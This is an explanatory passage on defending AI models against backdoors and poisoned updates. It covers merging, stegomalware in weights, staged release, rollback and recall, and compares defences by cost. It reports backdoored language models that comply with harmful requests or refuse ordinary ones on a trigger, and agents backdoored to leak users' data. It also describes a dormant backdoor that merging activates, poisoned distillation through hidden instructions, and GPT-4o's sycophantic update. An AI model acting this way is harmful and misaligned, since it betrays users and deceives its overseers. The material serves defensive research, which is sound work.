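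### Averaging a model with others

Model merging combines the weights of several models, usually ones that different people have fine-tuned from the same base. Developers use it to combine skills without further training, and it can also dilute a backdoor that only one of the models contains. *BadJudge* (2025) proposes merging as a defense for language models that grade other models' answers, using a plain average of two models' weights.

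With *N* models, the average is

θ_merged = θ_base + (1/*N*) Σ τᵢ

where τᵢ is the difference between model *i* and the base. Each model's changes shrink to 1/*N* of their original size. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, tested this on a backdoor that makes a language model comply with harmful requests when they contain a trigger phrase. One of the *N* models was backdoored.

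| Models averaged | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 4.2% |
| 6 or 7 | 0% |

The backdoor survived some dilution, then failed abruptly. Averaging six models removed it completely but also shrank any useful skill each model had learned to a sixth, and this test didn't measure that loss of skill. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker might get around dilution by strengthening the weights that matter most to the backdoor.

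Averaging is much less effective against a backdoor in the shared base, because the formula divides only the differences τᵢ by *N* and leaves θ_base unchanged. If all six models descend from one poisoned parent and their fine-tuning hasn't removed the backdoor, their average will probably have it too.

Merging can even activate a backdoor. Chen and colleagues designed a backdoor that stays dormant in the model the attacker publishes. On its own, that model refused every harmful request, with or without the trigger. When they merged it with a single coding model and kept both sets of changes at full size, the trigger worked 95.8% of the time. They explain that the published model's weights are just inside the region where it behaves safely, so merging pushes them out.

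An existing detector found no backdoor in the published model on any of three architectures, but performed well on the merged models. Pruning (setting the smallest 10% of the weights to zero) removed the backdoor if done before merging. Briefly fine-tuning on safe answers activated the backdoor instead. Anyone who merges, rounds or otherwise changes a model should therefore test the result, even if every model used to make it has passed.

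### Malware hidden in the weights

Small random changes work best against files hidden in a model's weights. *EvilModel* (2021) describes how an attacker can replace the last few bits of each weight with pieces of a malicious program. A 32-bit weight has 23 bits for its fractional part, and overwriting the lowest eight changes the weight by at most about 0.003%. A model with a billion weights could therefore carry a gigabyte of hidden data with almost no effect on its answers. The program does nothing until other code extracts and starts it, and the attacker has to get that code onto the machine too.

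The defender can overwrite the same eight bits with random ones. This again changes each weight by less than 0.003%, but it destroys the program, which needs nearly every bit to be right. On the two curves, the attack fails long before accuracy begins to drop. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) mentions two such methods from earlier research, random changes to bits and quantisation. Neither requires the defender to find the malware first. However, as described above, quantisation could activate a backdoor while destroying a hidden file.

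Some hiding methods add error correction, so the file can survive a certain amount of damage. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, defeat these by shuffling the weights. The neurons within a layer can stand in any order as long as the next layer's weights follow the same order:

*W*₂*P*ᵀ ReLU(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*x*)

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights of two successive layers, *P* shuffles the neurons between them, *P*ᵀ restores their order, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The output is the same, but a program that reads hidden bytes from their old positions gets different bytes.

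Wood and Stringer shuffle every weight in the model so that none ends up in its original position. On TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, this destroyed the hidden file in every trial, with every hiding method they tested. An earlier shuffling method had missed all files hidden in the embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens.

In practice, the shuffled model's outputs differ slightly from the original's, because rounding errors change when a computer adds the same terms in another order. TinyLlama's most likely next token stayed the same in about 98.7% of positions, and shuffling changed its outputs less than 8-bit quantisation did.

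An attacker can also hide data in a model by reordering its neurons. Wood and Stringer stored a 704-kilobyte animation this way in a model with 7 billion weights and recovered it perfectly, then erased it by shuffling the neurons again.

Shuffling a model's weights does not remove a backdoor, because it preserves everything the model computes, including its response to the trigger. Shuffling each car's weights differently would therefore produce 100,000 different files with the same weaknesses.

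### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Adding random noise to the weights is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor, because the attacker chooses how the weights encode it. In their 2024 work on removing backdoors without first detecting them, Goldwasser and colleagues instead randomize the queries sent to the model. Their methods don't require inspecting the weights, so they can work even on the provably undetectable backdoors described earlier.

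They illustrate the idea with a program *P* that adds and subtracts modulo *n*, meaning that results wrap around to 0 on reaching *n*, like hours on a clock. Suppose *P* is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks for

*P*( *P*(*x* + *u*) + *P*(*y* − *u*) )

The two *u*'s cancel, so the result is *x* + *y* if all three answers are right. With *n* = 100, *x* = 37, *y* = 58 and *u* = 81, the program computes 37 + 81 = 18 and 58 − 81 = 77 modulo 100, and then 18 + 77 = 95, which is 37 + 58.

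If the three errors are independent, all three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. That is worse than asking once, but the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the majority answer. After 101 rounds the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, and after 301 rounds about once in 40,000. If *P* also had a backdoor that gave a false answer for 37 + 58, it would have little effect, because the user would almost never ask *P* that exact question.

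The example relies on the errors being scattered at random. An attacker could make *P* wrong on every sum that starts with 37, which is only 1% of all sums, and then the first step would fail in every round. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues' methods for machine-learning models use related inputs that each look like a random ordinary input when taken alone. If the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, which the user can test, each answer is probably right, whatever input the attacker has targeted.

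Combining the answers requires a known relationship between them, such as the one between answers to addition problems. The guarantees therefore cover only tasks whose correct labels nearly follow certain kinds of function.

| Correct labels are close to | What the method produces |
|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function, a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs | A complete clean model |
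| A linear function | A clean answer to each question |
| A polynomial in several variables | A clean answer to each question |

For a linear function, for example, the user can write an input as a combination of random inputs, run the model on each, and combine the outputs in the same way. This guarantees essentially the same result whether or not the model has a backdoor. The result can still be wrong, as a clean model's output can be.

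These conditions concern the task, which the attacker doesn't control, so they don't limit how malicious the model can be. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method can work without some assumption about the task. Nobody knows a suitable relationship for recognising traffic signs or writing software, so the guarantees don't cover those tasks. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

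Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, fails against backdoors. It makes many slightly altered versions of an input, for instance by adding noise to the pixels, and returns the model's most common answer. This works if the model is right about most inputs close to the original. An attacker who plants a backdoor can make the model wrong about all inputs close to one that contains the trigger, without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. For example, if the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, a little pixel noise leaves the sticker clearly visible, so the model still answers "speed limit" for nearly every version, and smoothing returns that answer.

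## Staged release, rollback and recall

A backdoor can pass every acceptance test and survive random noise, so a producer also has to plan for accepting a poisoned update by mistake. Containment means limiting how many copies of the model run an update, and for how long, whether or not anyone judged the update correctly.

A staged release sends an update to a small group of copies before the rest. A rollback returns the producer's own fleet to an earlier version. A recall is an attempt to find and withdraw everything made from a poisoned version, including models the producer doesn't control.

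### Releasing an update in stages

The car manufacturer could release its snow update like this.

1. Keep the current version stored on every car. This is the known-good version, although "known-good" only means that the fleet has used it for some time without anyone finding a serious fault.
2. Pick 1,000 cars at random as the first group, and another 1,000 as a comparison group that stays on the current version.
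3. Write down the stop conditions, the measurements that will halt the release. One might be any crash of the classifier, and another a clear rise in how often drivers override the car compared with the comparison group.
4. Send the update to the first group and wait for a fixed time, often called a soak or bake-in period.
5. If the measurements meet a stop condition, return the group to the known-good version. If not, send the update to 10,000 cars, wait again, and then release it to all.
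6. Keep measuring after the full release, and keep the old version.

Employees' cars would make a convenient first group but a poor sample. They mostly drive near the company's offices, and an attacker who knows this can choose a trigger that doesn't occur there.

An intruder who controls the release system could skip the early stages and go straight to the full release. To make this harder, the manufacturer can give a separate team its own key and program each car to install an update only if that team has used its key to approve the stage that includes that car.

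### What 1,000 cars can reveal

Suppose an update has a fault that appears once per 10,000 copy-days, where a copy-day is one copy running for one day. If faults occur independently, the chance that *n* copies show at least one in *t* days is

1 − e^(−*nt*/10,000)

| First group | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars (0.1%) | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| 1,000 cars (1%) | 10% | 50% | 95% |
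| 10,000 cars (10%) | 63% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

With 1,000 cars in the first stage, the manufacturer has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault on the first day and about a 50% chance within a week. Adding a second stage of 10,000 cars for three days brings the total to 37,000 car-days and raises the chance to about 98%. Without stages, the fault would occur ten times a day across the whole fleet.

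The formula depends only on the number of copy-days, so running 1,000 cars for ten days is as likely to reveal the fault as running 10,000 cars for one day. The smaller group is safer if the fault could hit every copy at once, but the larger one saves time and covers more kinds of road and weather.

All these figures assume that somebody recognises the first fault as a fault. That is reasonable for a crash but not for a misread sign. If drivers in the first group normally override their cars 70 times a week, chance alone moves that number up or down by about eight. The fault would add 0.7 overrides a week, which is too few to notice against that variation.

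A backdoor can be even harder to detect, because an attacker who puts up the stickers personally can wait until all 100,000 cars have the update. The backdoor then causes no faults during the first stage, so adding more cars or days to that stage won't reveal it. A trigger that depends on the date would have the same effect.

Staged release works better against triggers that can occur without the attacker's involvement. The file path that Hu and colleagues used, for example, could turn up in the work of somebody in the first group to receive the update. If the attacker can wait to use the trigger until the update is widely deployed, the damage depends on how fast the manufacturer can detect the first attacks and roll back.

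### Going back to an old version

The signed version number lets the cars distinguish a deliberate rollback from a rollback attack. If release 42 has the backdoor, the manufacturer lists the weights from release 41 in a new release 43. The cars accept release 43 because its number is higher, but they reject the original release 41 if an attacker sends it. Cars that still store the old weights can check their hash and switch to them without downloading them again.

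Some devices automatically return to the previous version when a new one fails to start. This is useful, but an attacker who can make the new version fail could use it to bring back an old version with a known backdoor. Each release should therefore list the versions that devices must no longer run.

AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a guide for its cloud customers, recommends keeping old versions of the training data as well as the models, and recording who changed the data, what they changed and when. If the manufacturer rolls back the model but leaves the stickered photographs in its dataset, the next training run may recreate the backdoor. The data history also helps the manufacturer choose a version from before the poisoning, which may not be the most recent one.

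### The cost of waiting

Staging leaves the model itself unchanged but keeps most of the fleet on the old version for longer. If an update fixes the misreading of one road sign in a hundred and each car reads 100 signs a day, holding it back from 99,000 cars causes 99,000 avoidable errors a day.

The delay from a staged release is harder to accept when the update removes a danger. Suppose the update fixes the sticker backdoor from the earlier example, which is already in the fleet and causes 1,800 misread stop signs a day. The table compares two schedules with an immediate release to all cars.

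| Time with 1,000 cars, then with 10,000 | Extra misread stop signs | Chance of seeing a fault that appears once per 10,000 copy-days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, then 3 days | 17,300 | 98% |
| 2 hours, then 6 hours | 550 | 23% |

The short schedule would miss most rare faults, but it would still catch one that crashes every car within minutes. That seems a good trade-off for an urgent fix. A rollback may be better than either schedule because the old version has already had months of use, though it brings back any flaws that later updates corrected.

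### CrowdStrike's faulty file

A company that puts speed first may skip the stages, as CrowdStrike did until July 2024 with some updates to Falcon, its security program for customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program, including its machine-learning models, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing new attacks for the program to detect were released without these stages because they were meant for responding quickly to new threats.

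At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files, and it made Windows crash. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected an estimated 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

CrowdStrike's file had already passed a check. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required 21 input values but the program supplied only 20. The check didn't catch this because the checking tool also expected 21. Earlier tests and files had accepted any value in the last field, so the program had never tried to read the missing value.

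Even a short first stage would very probably have exposed the error, because machines crashed the next time Windows sent the program a certain type of notification. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of the affected machines and had taken the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet fetched it, but it didn't repair the ones that had crashed. A remote rollback works only on copies that still run well enough to receive it. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, administrators had to apply the workaround to each computer separately unless they could automate it. About 99% of Falcon installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the release of the faulty file, which had been available for little more than an hour.

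CrowdStrike now sends these files to successively larger groups, collects measurements between stages, and lets customers decide when to install them. These files are not model updates, but chat templates are similar. They are small but change what a much larger product does, and a producer may be tempted to release them less carefully than weights.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

A first stage protects the fleet only if its stop conditions measure the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

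OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that other tests also looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it. People tend to like flattery, so the sycophancy probably improved the user feedback that should have stopped the release. The same liking for flattery may have helped cause the sycophancy, because the update's training had made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

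OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday it was clear that the updated model was sycophantic, and that night OpenAI reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users did not have to repair anything because the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

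OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user tests look good, and to add an early stage for users who want to give direct feedback.

### Slower rollbacks at Anthropic

Faults that don't crash anything can last much longer. In 2025, a change to the way Anthropic served its Claude models put Thai or Chinese characters into a few answers to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the start of the fault to 25 August and the rollback to 2 September. Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters.

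In spring 2026, Anthropic reversed three changes to the settings and instructions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The changes did not affect the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning once when a user resumes an idle session; a bug deleted it at every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
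| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately and told users about it, so those 34 days partly reflect a disagreement about what users wanted. The second was a bug that got past human and automated code reviews, use by Anthropic's staff, and several kinds of test. The third had shown no problem in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test.

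The changes were also hard to tell apart. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline that was hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. A manufacturer that stages several updates at once could have the same difficulty, and should at least record which combination of updates each car had on each day. Anthropic has promised soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the agent less capable.

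CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw a file that crashed computers, OpenAI took about four days to start withdrawing a flattering model, and Anthropic took up to two weeks to fix a forgetful agent. These cases are too few to establish an average. But nobody was trying to hide the faults, and millions of people could see their effects, so a backdoor that rarely fires would presumably take longer to deal with than any of them.

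### Models made from the poisoned one

A rollback affects only the manufacturer's own fleet. By the time the manufacturer finds a backdoor in its road-sign classifier, a second company may have fine-tuned the classifier for foreign signs, a third may have merged that version with other models, and a fourth may have distilled it into a different model.

Further training often leaves a backdoor in place. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that backdoors in pretrained models can survive adaptation and carry over to new tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured this for agents. The researchers planted backdoors that made an agent send a user's private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared, then continued training on clean data.

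The backdoor survived training on clean examples in both benchmarks. On τ-Bench, where agents serve customers by calling tools, the backdoored models trained on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly general ones, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On WebArena, where agents use websites, the clean examples came from an unpoisoned version of the dataset that the researchers had earlier poisoned. The attack still succeeded every time, even though training on this data should have been a good way to overwrite the backdoor.

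Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples, didn't help either. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored τ-Bench agent on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it for completing them. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in training, so the agent never leaked data and was never discouraged from leaking it. Even with the trigger present, the reward would have done little to discourage leaks, because an agent can leak data and still complete its task.

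In the clean-data tests, the models had started with poison in 50% of the training examples on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena. The effects of less poison might fade sooner, but earlier examples with less poison gave mixed results. One of Souly and colleagues' backdoors slowly weakened under clean training, but Hu and colleagues' strongest one did not.

The victims in such a case may never have heard of the original producer. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin describe a product manager whose company has fine-tuned a public model. He asks an agent running on that model for a memo. The agent visits a blog with a hidden paragraph about web accessibility, which triggers the back door, and it sends his confidential figures to the attacker before delivering the memo.

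Merging is less predictable, since it can dilute a backdoor or activate a dormant one, as Chen and colleagues found. Distillation passes on behaviour through the original model's answers rather than its weights. If the training prompts never contain the trigger, the new model will probably learn only the ordinary behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector depends on this. A trigger that occurs naturally in prompts is more dangerous, because some of the recorded answers may contain the attack.

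Distillation can create a backdoor even when the original model, the teacher, is clean. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that a teacher processed while generating training examples for a smaller model. The teacher sometimes followed the instructions, and those examples went into the training set.

| | Poisoned share of recordings | Attack success before training on them | Attack success afterwards |
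|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 5% | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 2.3% | 41% | 92% |

The "before" figures are how often the smaller model already followed the same hidden instructions. In a case like this there is no poisoned parent model to withdraw, so a recall has to start from the recordings.

### What a recall needs to know

Recalling a poisoned file requires finding everything derived from it. Provenance records usually list what went into a given model, so finding a file's descendants means collecting these records and building an index from each source to whatever was made from it. This works only if each record identifies its sources exactly. A name such as "traffic-sign classifier" isn't enough, because the March and April versions share it.

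| How someone made the new model | What its record has to contain |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or training an adapter | Hash of the starting weights; hashes of the training data |
| Merging | Hash of every model in the merge, and how much each contributed |
| Quantisation | Hash of the source weights and of any calibration data; the settings |
| Distillation | Exact version of the teacher; hash of the recorded answers; where and when the teacher produced them |

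Each record also needs the hash of the finished files, including templates, and a way to contact whoever made them. For datasets, it should list who contributed each part. If a contractor turns out to be malicious, the manufacturer can then find the models trained on that contractor's photographs. Each producer also needs a list of where it sent the files so that it can reach the copies.

A recall can trace the models derived from a poisoned parent only if their makers recorded the source. If each maker has a 90% chance of recording it correctly, a search will find 90% of the models one step from the parent but only 73% of those three steps away. A recall needs less detail than an exact rebuild, because knowing the source is enough to decide whether a model belongs on the recall list.

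A model on the list may not have the backdoor, so somebody still has to test it. A recall often starts because somebody has found the trigger, which makes testing far easier than before release. The second company can show its foreign-sign classifier a few hundred stickered stop signs and count the errors. Frequent errors would show that the model has the backdoor. Even if there are no errors, the attacker may have planted a second trigger that nobody has found, so replacing the model is safer.

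Whether anyone can enforce a recall depends on who runs the model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a suspected way around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the reason but announced the same day that the company was switching off both models for all customers. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The case shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model that runs only on servers it controls, although it did not involve rolling back a faulty update.

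Nobody can do that with weights that people have downloaded. The publisher can remove the file from a public hub and warn the people it knows about, but each of them has to act. The second company would have to fine-tune a clean version of the classifier again, which is straightforward only if it has kept its photographs of foreign signs.

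## The defences compared by attacker and by accuracy cost

A carmaker can combine many defences, but each takes time, costs money or reduces accuracy, and none works against every attacker. In the table below, "prevents" means the attack fails unless the attacker also defeats the defence, for instance by stealing a key. "Limits" means the attack becomes harder, rarer or less widespread, and "depends" means the condition given determines the outcome.

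| Defence | Data contributor | Update contributor | Compromised producer | Channel attacker | Local tamperer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among separately trained models | Limits: proven up to a set number of examples | Does not address: built for pooled data | Does not address: attacker runs the training | Does not address: acts after training | Does not address: acts after training |
| Clipping and filtering shared updates | Limits: poisoned data arrives as a capped update | Limits: caps each round, but filters fail at half | Does not address: attacker runs the server | Does not address: acts after training | Does not address: acts after training |
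| Hash check on download and loading | Does not address: poison is in the approved file | Does not address: poison is in the approved file | Does not address: attacker supplies the hash | Prevents: altered file does not match | Depends: catches edits to the file, not to memory |
| Run-time weight checks | Does not address: weights are as approved | Does not address: weights are as approved | Does not address: weights are as approved | Does not address: reference comes from the delivered file | Limits: catch most changes in memory |
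| Signatures with version numbers and expiry dates | Does not address: producer signs the poison | Does not address: producer signs the poison | Depends: on splitting keys among people | Prevents: cars reject forged and outdated files | Depends: on a check at every load |
| Training records and spot checks | Limits: faster recall | Depends: on recording who sent what | Depends: on an independent checker | Does not address: left to signatures | Does not address: acts after training |
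| Acceptance tests | Limits: find some backdoors | Limits: find some backdoors | Depends: on outside testers | Does not address: swap follows the test | Does not address: edit follows the test |
| Different weights in each copy | Does not address: copies probably inherit the backdoor | Does not address: same reason | Does not address: same reason | Does not address: attacker replaces the whole file | Depends: on keeping the layout of the weights secret |
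| Random noise | Depends: on how the weights encode the backdoor | Depends: on how the weights encode the backdoor | Depends: attacker can prepare for it | Depends: destroys hidden files, not sturdy backdoors | Does not address: edit follows the noise |
| Staged release and rollback | Limits: fewer copies at first, faster withdrawal | Limits: same reason | Depends: on a separate key for each stage | Does not address: swapped files skip the stages | Depends: on a clean spare copy |

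Defenders can fully block only the channel attacker. This attacker changes a file after someone has approved it, so a car can check the file against the approved version. Attackers who contribute data or updates act before approval, when there is no correct version to compare with.

Most useful defences against a compromised producer need someone the attacker doesn't control, such as a second key holder, an outside tester or a separate team that approves each stage. A producer that runs all of these defences from one account gains very little protection.

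Different weights do little against these five attackers because the method is aimed at altered road signs, not at poisoned updates.

### What each defence costs

The accuracy column gives percentage points lost on ordinary inputs.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Other costs | Data and year | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among 50 models | About 8 or more | 50 models run on every picture | Traffic signs, 2020 | Levine and Feizi |
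| Filtering, clipping and noise (FLAME) | 0.3, but up to 5.0 in other tests | Server has to see each update | CIFAR-10 for the 0.3, 2021 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Krum | 9.3 with similar data, 32.1 with uneven data | Discards all updates but one | Colon tissue, 2026 | Abed and colleagues |
| Hash checks and signatures | 0 | Minutes per 100 GB; keys to protect | Any | Follows from the design |
| Run-time check (RADAR) | 0 if intact, 3.5–9.1 after a repair | 1.8% more running time | ImageNet, 2021 | Li, Rakin and colleagues |
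| PARDEF | 1.6–5.3 | Up to about 7% more median response time | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, 2026 | Duan and colleagues |
| Spot checks on training (AFTUNE) | 0 | 11–83% more training time; up to 304 GB of storage | Language and image models, 2026 | Jin and colleagues |
| Acceptance tests | 0 | Delays and false alarms | Any | Follows from the design |
| Attractors in each copy (QIM) | 0.5 and 1.8 | 0.4 ms per picture | Traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 2023 | Zhang and colleagues |
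| Pool of retrained noisy models (Morphence-2.0) | 0.3–4.2 | Ten models, replaced regularly | CIFAR-10, 2022 | Amich and colleagues |
| Random noise | 5, with the backdoor still working | Can wake dormant backdoors | Several image datasets, 2021 | Hong and colleagues |
| Staged release | 0 | Most of the fleet keeps old faults for longer | Any | Follows from the design |

Ranking the defences by the table's second column would mean little, because the same defence can lose a lot of accuracy on one test and little on another. ONION, for example, protects text classifiers by deleting words that look out of place. *Patronus* (2025) reports that, against one attack, ONION lowered accuracy by 12.7 points on a dataset of film-review sentences and by 0.2 points on a spam dataset. Deleting a word probably does more harm to a short sentence than to a long email.

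The loss of accuracy also depends on model size. PARDEF lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.37 points for a small image model with 5 million weights and by 2.06 points for a larger model of the same design with 22 million weights.

### Costs measured on models that nobody poisoned

Researchers usually measure how much accuracy a defence removes from a poisoned model, although most of the updates a manufacturer handles are clean. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained a twin for each poisoned model, with the same settings but at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. They then applied the same defence to both. Fine-tuning lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 2.10 points but the twin's by only 0.13.

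Seven of the eight defences reduced the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, which makes a model unlearn training examples flagged as suspicious, ruined 41 of 50 twins in a wider test.

Some published costs are also negative, meaning that accuracy rose after the defence was applied. Xu and colleagues traced many of these to one training setting in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark. For three of its 16 attacks, the training program omitted the usual reduction in the size of weight adjustments towards the end of training. This left the models undertrained, so fine-tuning them as a defence also provided some of the missing training. Correcting the setting for one of these attacks changed the average cost of three such defences on clean twins from −1.84 to +0.78 points. Applying the faulty setting to an attack that had used the normal one changed the average cost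 from +0.50 to −2.08 points.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning, which removes little-used neurons and then retrains the model, lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. The papers almost never reported running time or memory use. They also re-ran 16 defences in over 3,000 experiments and found that their effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports the same sensitivity to set-up when participants hold different facts about the same people, and warns that published improvements may reflect the configuration rather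 than a better method.

### Several defences on the same models

A fairer comparison runs every defence on the same models against the same attacks. *SoK* (2025), a federated-learning benchmark that shares its short title with the review, did this for 17 defences and 15 attacks. The table gives averages over seven data-poisoning attacks, two training methods, and both even and uneven data. Accuracy was measured under attack, so the figures don't isolate each defence's accuracy cost.

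| Rule | Digits: accuracy | Digits: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 89.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 88.4% | 29.1% | 61.8% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several updates) | 92.7% | 32.5% | 68.0% | 8.6% |
| Median | 90.1% | 42.4% | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 94.2% | 18.8% | 71.3% | 46.3% |
| CRFL | 88.3% | 76.0% | 53.9% | 63.4% |
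| FLAME | 95.3% | 22.2% | 67.8% | 17.9% |

FLTrust stopped more attacks than any other rule on digits, but it let nearly half of them through on CIFAR-10. Krum did very well on CIFAR-10, although Nguyen and colleagues had found that it let a backdoor through 100% of the time on the same dataset. The attackers in their study disguised their updates, which may explain the contradiction. A manufacturer that read only one of these papers could easily have picked the wrong rule.

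The rules also differ in computing time. Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging but were still quick. DeepSight, which examines each update in several ways, took 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested defences on the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat against two kinds of backdoor. One made the model refuse ordinary requests, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. The last column gives perplexity (prediction error) for the models with the refusal backdoor.

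| Defence | Attack success: refusal | Attack success: harmful requests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.66 |
| Rounding the weights | 81.5% | 83.0% | 7.56 |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.93 |
| CROW (trains the layers to agree more closely) | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen (checks each token against a second model) | 0.1% | 42.2% | 7.66 |

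(The paper's table of defences gives 96.1% instead of 84.2% for harmful requests with no defence, but that figure matches its results for a different task.)

CROW almost eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the other backdoor. CleanGen's 42.2% is better than it looks, because the poisoned models complied with about 33% of harmful requests even without the trigger. The perplexity column shows none of this, and by that measure only pruning appears to reduce the model's performance.

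Some benchmarks combine security and accuracy in one score. TrojAI multiplies the share of attack success that a defence removes by the share of accuracy it keeps. A defence that removes 90% of attack success and keeps 99% of accuracy scores 0.89, the same as one that removes 95% and keeps 94%, even though the second would leave the fleet less accurate in everyday use. Reese and colleagues therefore let users set acceptable limits for security and accuracy separately. In one of their comparisons, pruning left clean image classifiers with 51% accuracy, while a method that corrects suspicious activations left them with 98%.

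### When is half a percentage point worth losing?

A fleet of 10,000 cars, each reading 100 signs a day, makes one million readings a day. A defence that lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points adds 5,000 errors a day, or 1,825,000 a year, whether or not anyone attacks.

What the defence saves depends on the probability, reach and severity of an attack. Let *P* be the chance of an attack in a given year, *M* the number of signs it would make the fleet misread, and *e* the share of those misreadings that the defence prevents. Let *s* be the severity, meaning how many ordinary errors do as much harm as one misreading caused by the attacker. The defence breaks even when

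*P* × *M* × *e* × *s* = 1,825,000

In the earlier sticker example, a fleet of this size would misread 180 stop signs a day, or 2,520 in two weeks. In the table, we assume that the defence prevents 90% of these errors.

| Assumptions | Misreadings prevented per year, on average | Severity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an attack each year, lasting two weeks | 227 | 8,000 |
| The same, but an attack is certain each year | 2,268 | 800 |
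| 10% chance, but the attack lasts all year | 5,913 | 310 |
| 10% chance, two weeks, and staged release confines it to 1% of cars | 2.3 | 800,000 |
| 10% chance, two weeks, and the defence costs only 0.05 points | 227 | 800 |

A severity of 8,000 is conceivable, because most ordinary misreadings do no harm. The car sees the same sign in many video frames and may also have a map. If one in ten million ordinary misreadings causes a crash, compared with one in a thousand misread stop signs, the severity is 10,000 and the defence is just worth the accuracy it loses.

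The fourth row shows how one defence can make another not worth using. If staged release reliably confined attacks to 1% of the fleet, hardly any loss of accuracy from a second defence would be worth accepting. But if the attacker waits for the full release, the first row applies again.

The timing of the defence matters even more. If the manufacturer runs the defence only during an attack, it adds 5,000 errors a day and prevents 162 misreadings, so it breaks even at a severity of 31. Defences that reduce accuracy may therefore make more sense as emergency measures than as permanent ones.

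A repair that runs only after an alarm reduces accuracy less for the same reason. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Xu and colleagues found that forcing its repair step on clean models lowered accuracy by 3.40 points, which for this fleet would mean 34,000 more errors a day. If the repair ran only on flagged updates and the detector flagged 1% of clean ones, the average would be 340 more errors a day.

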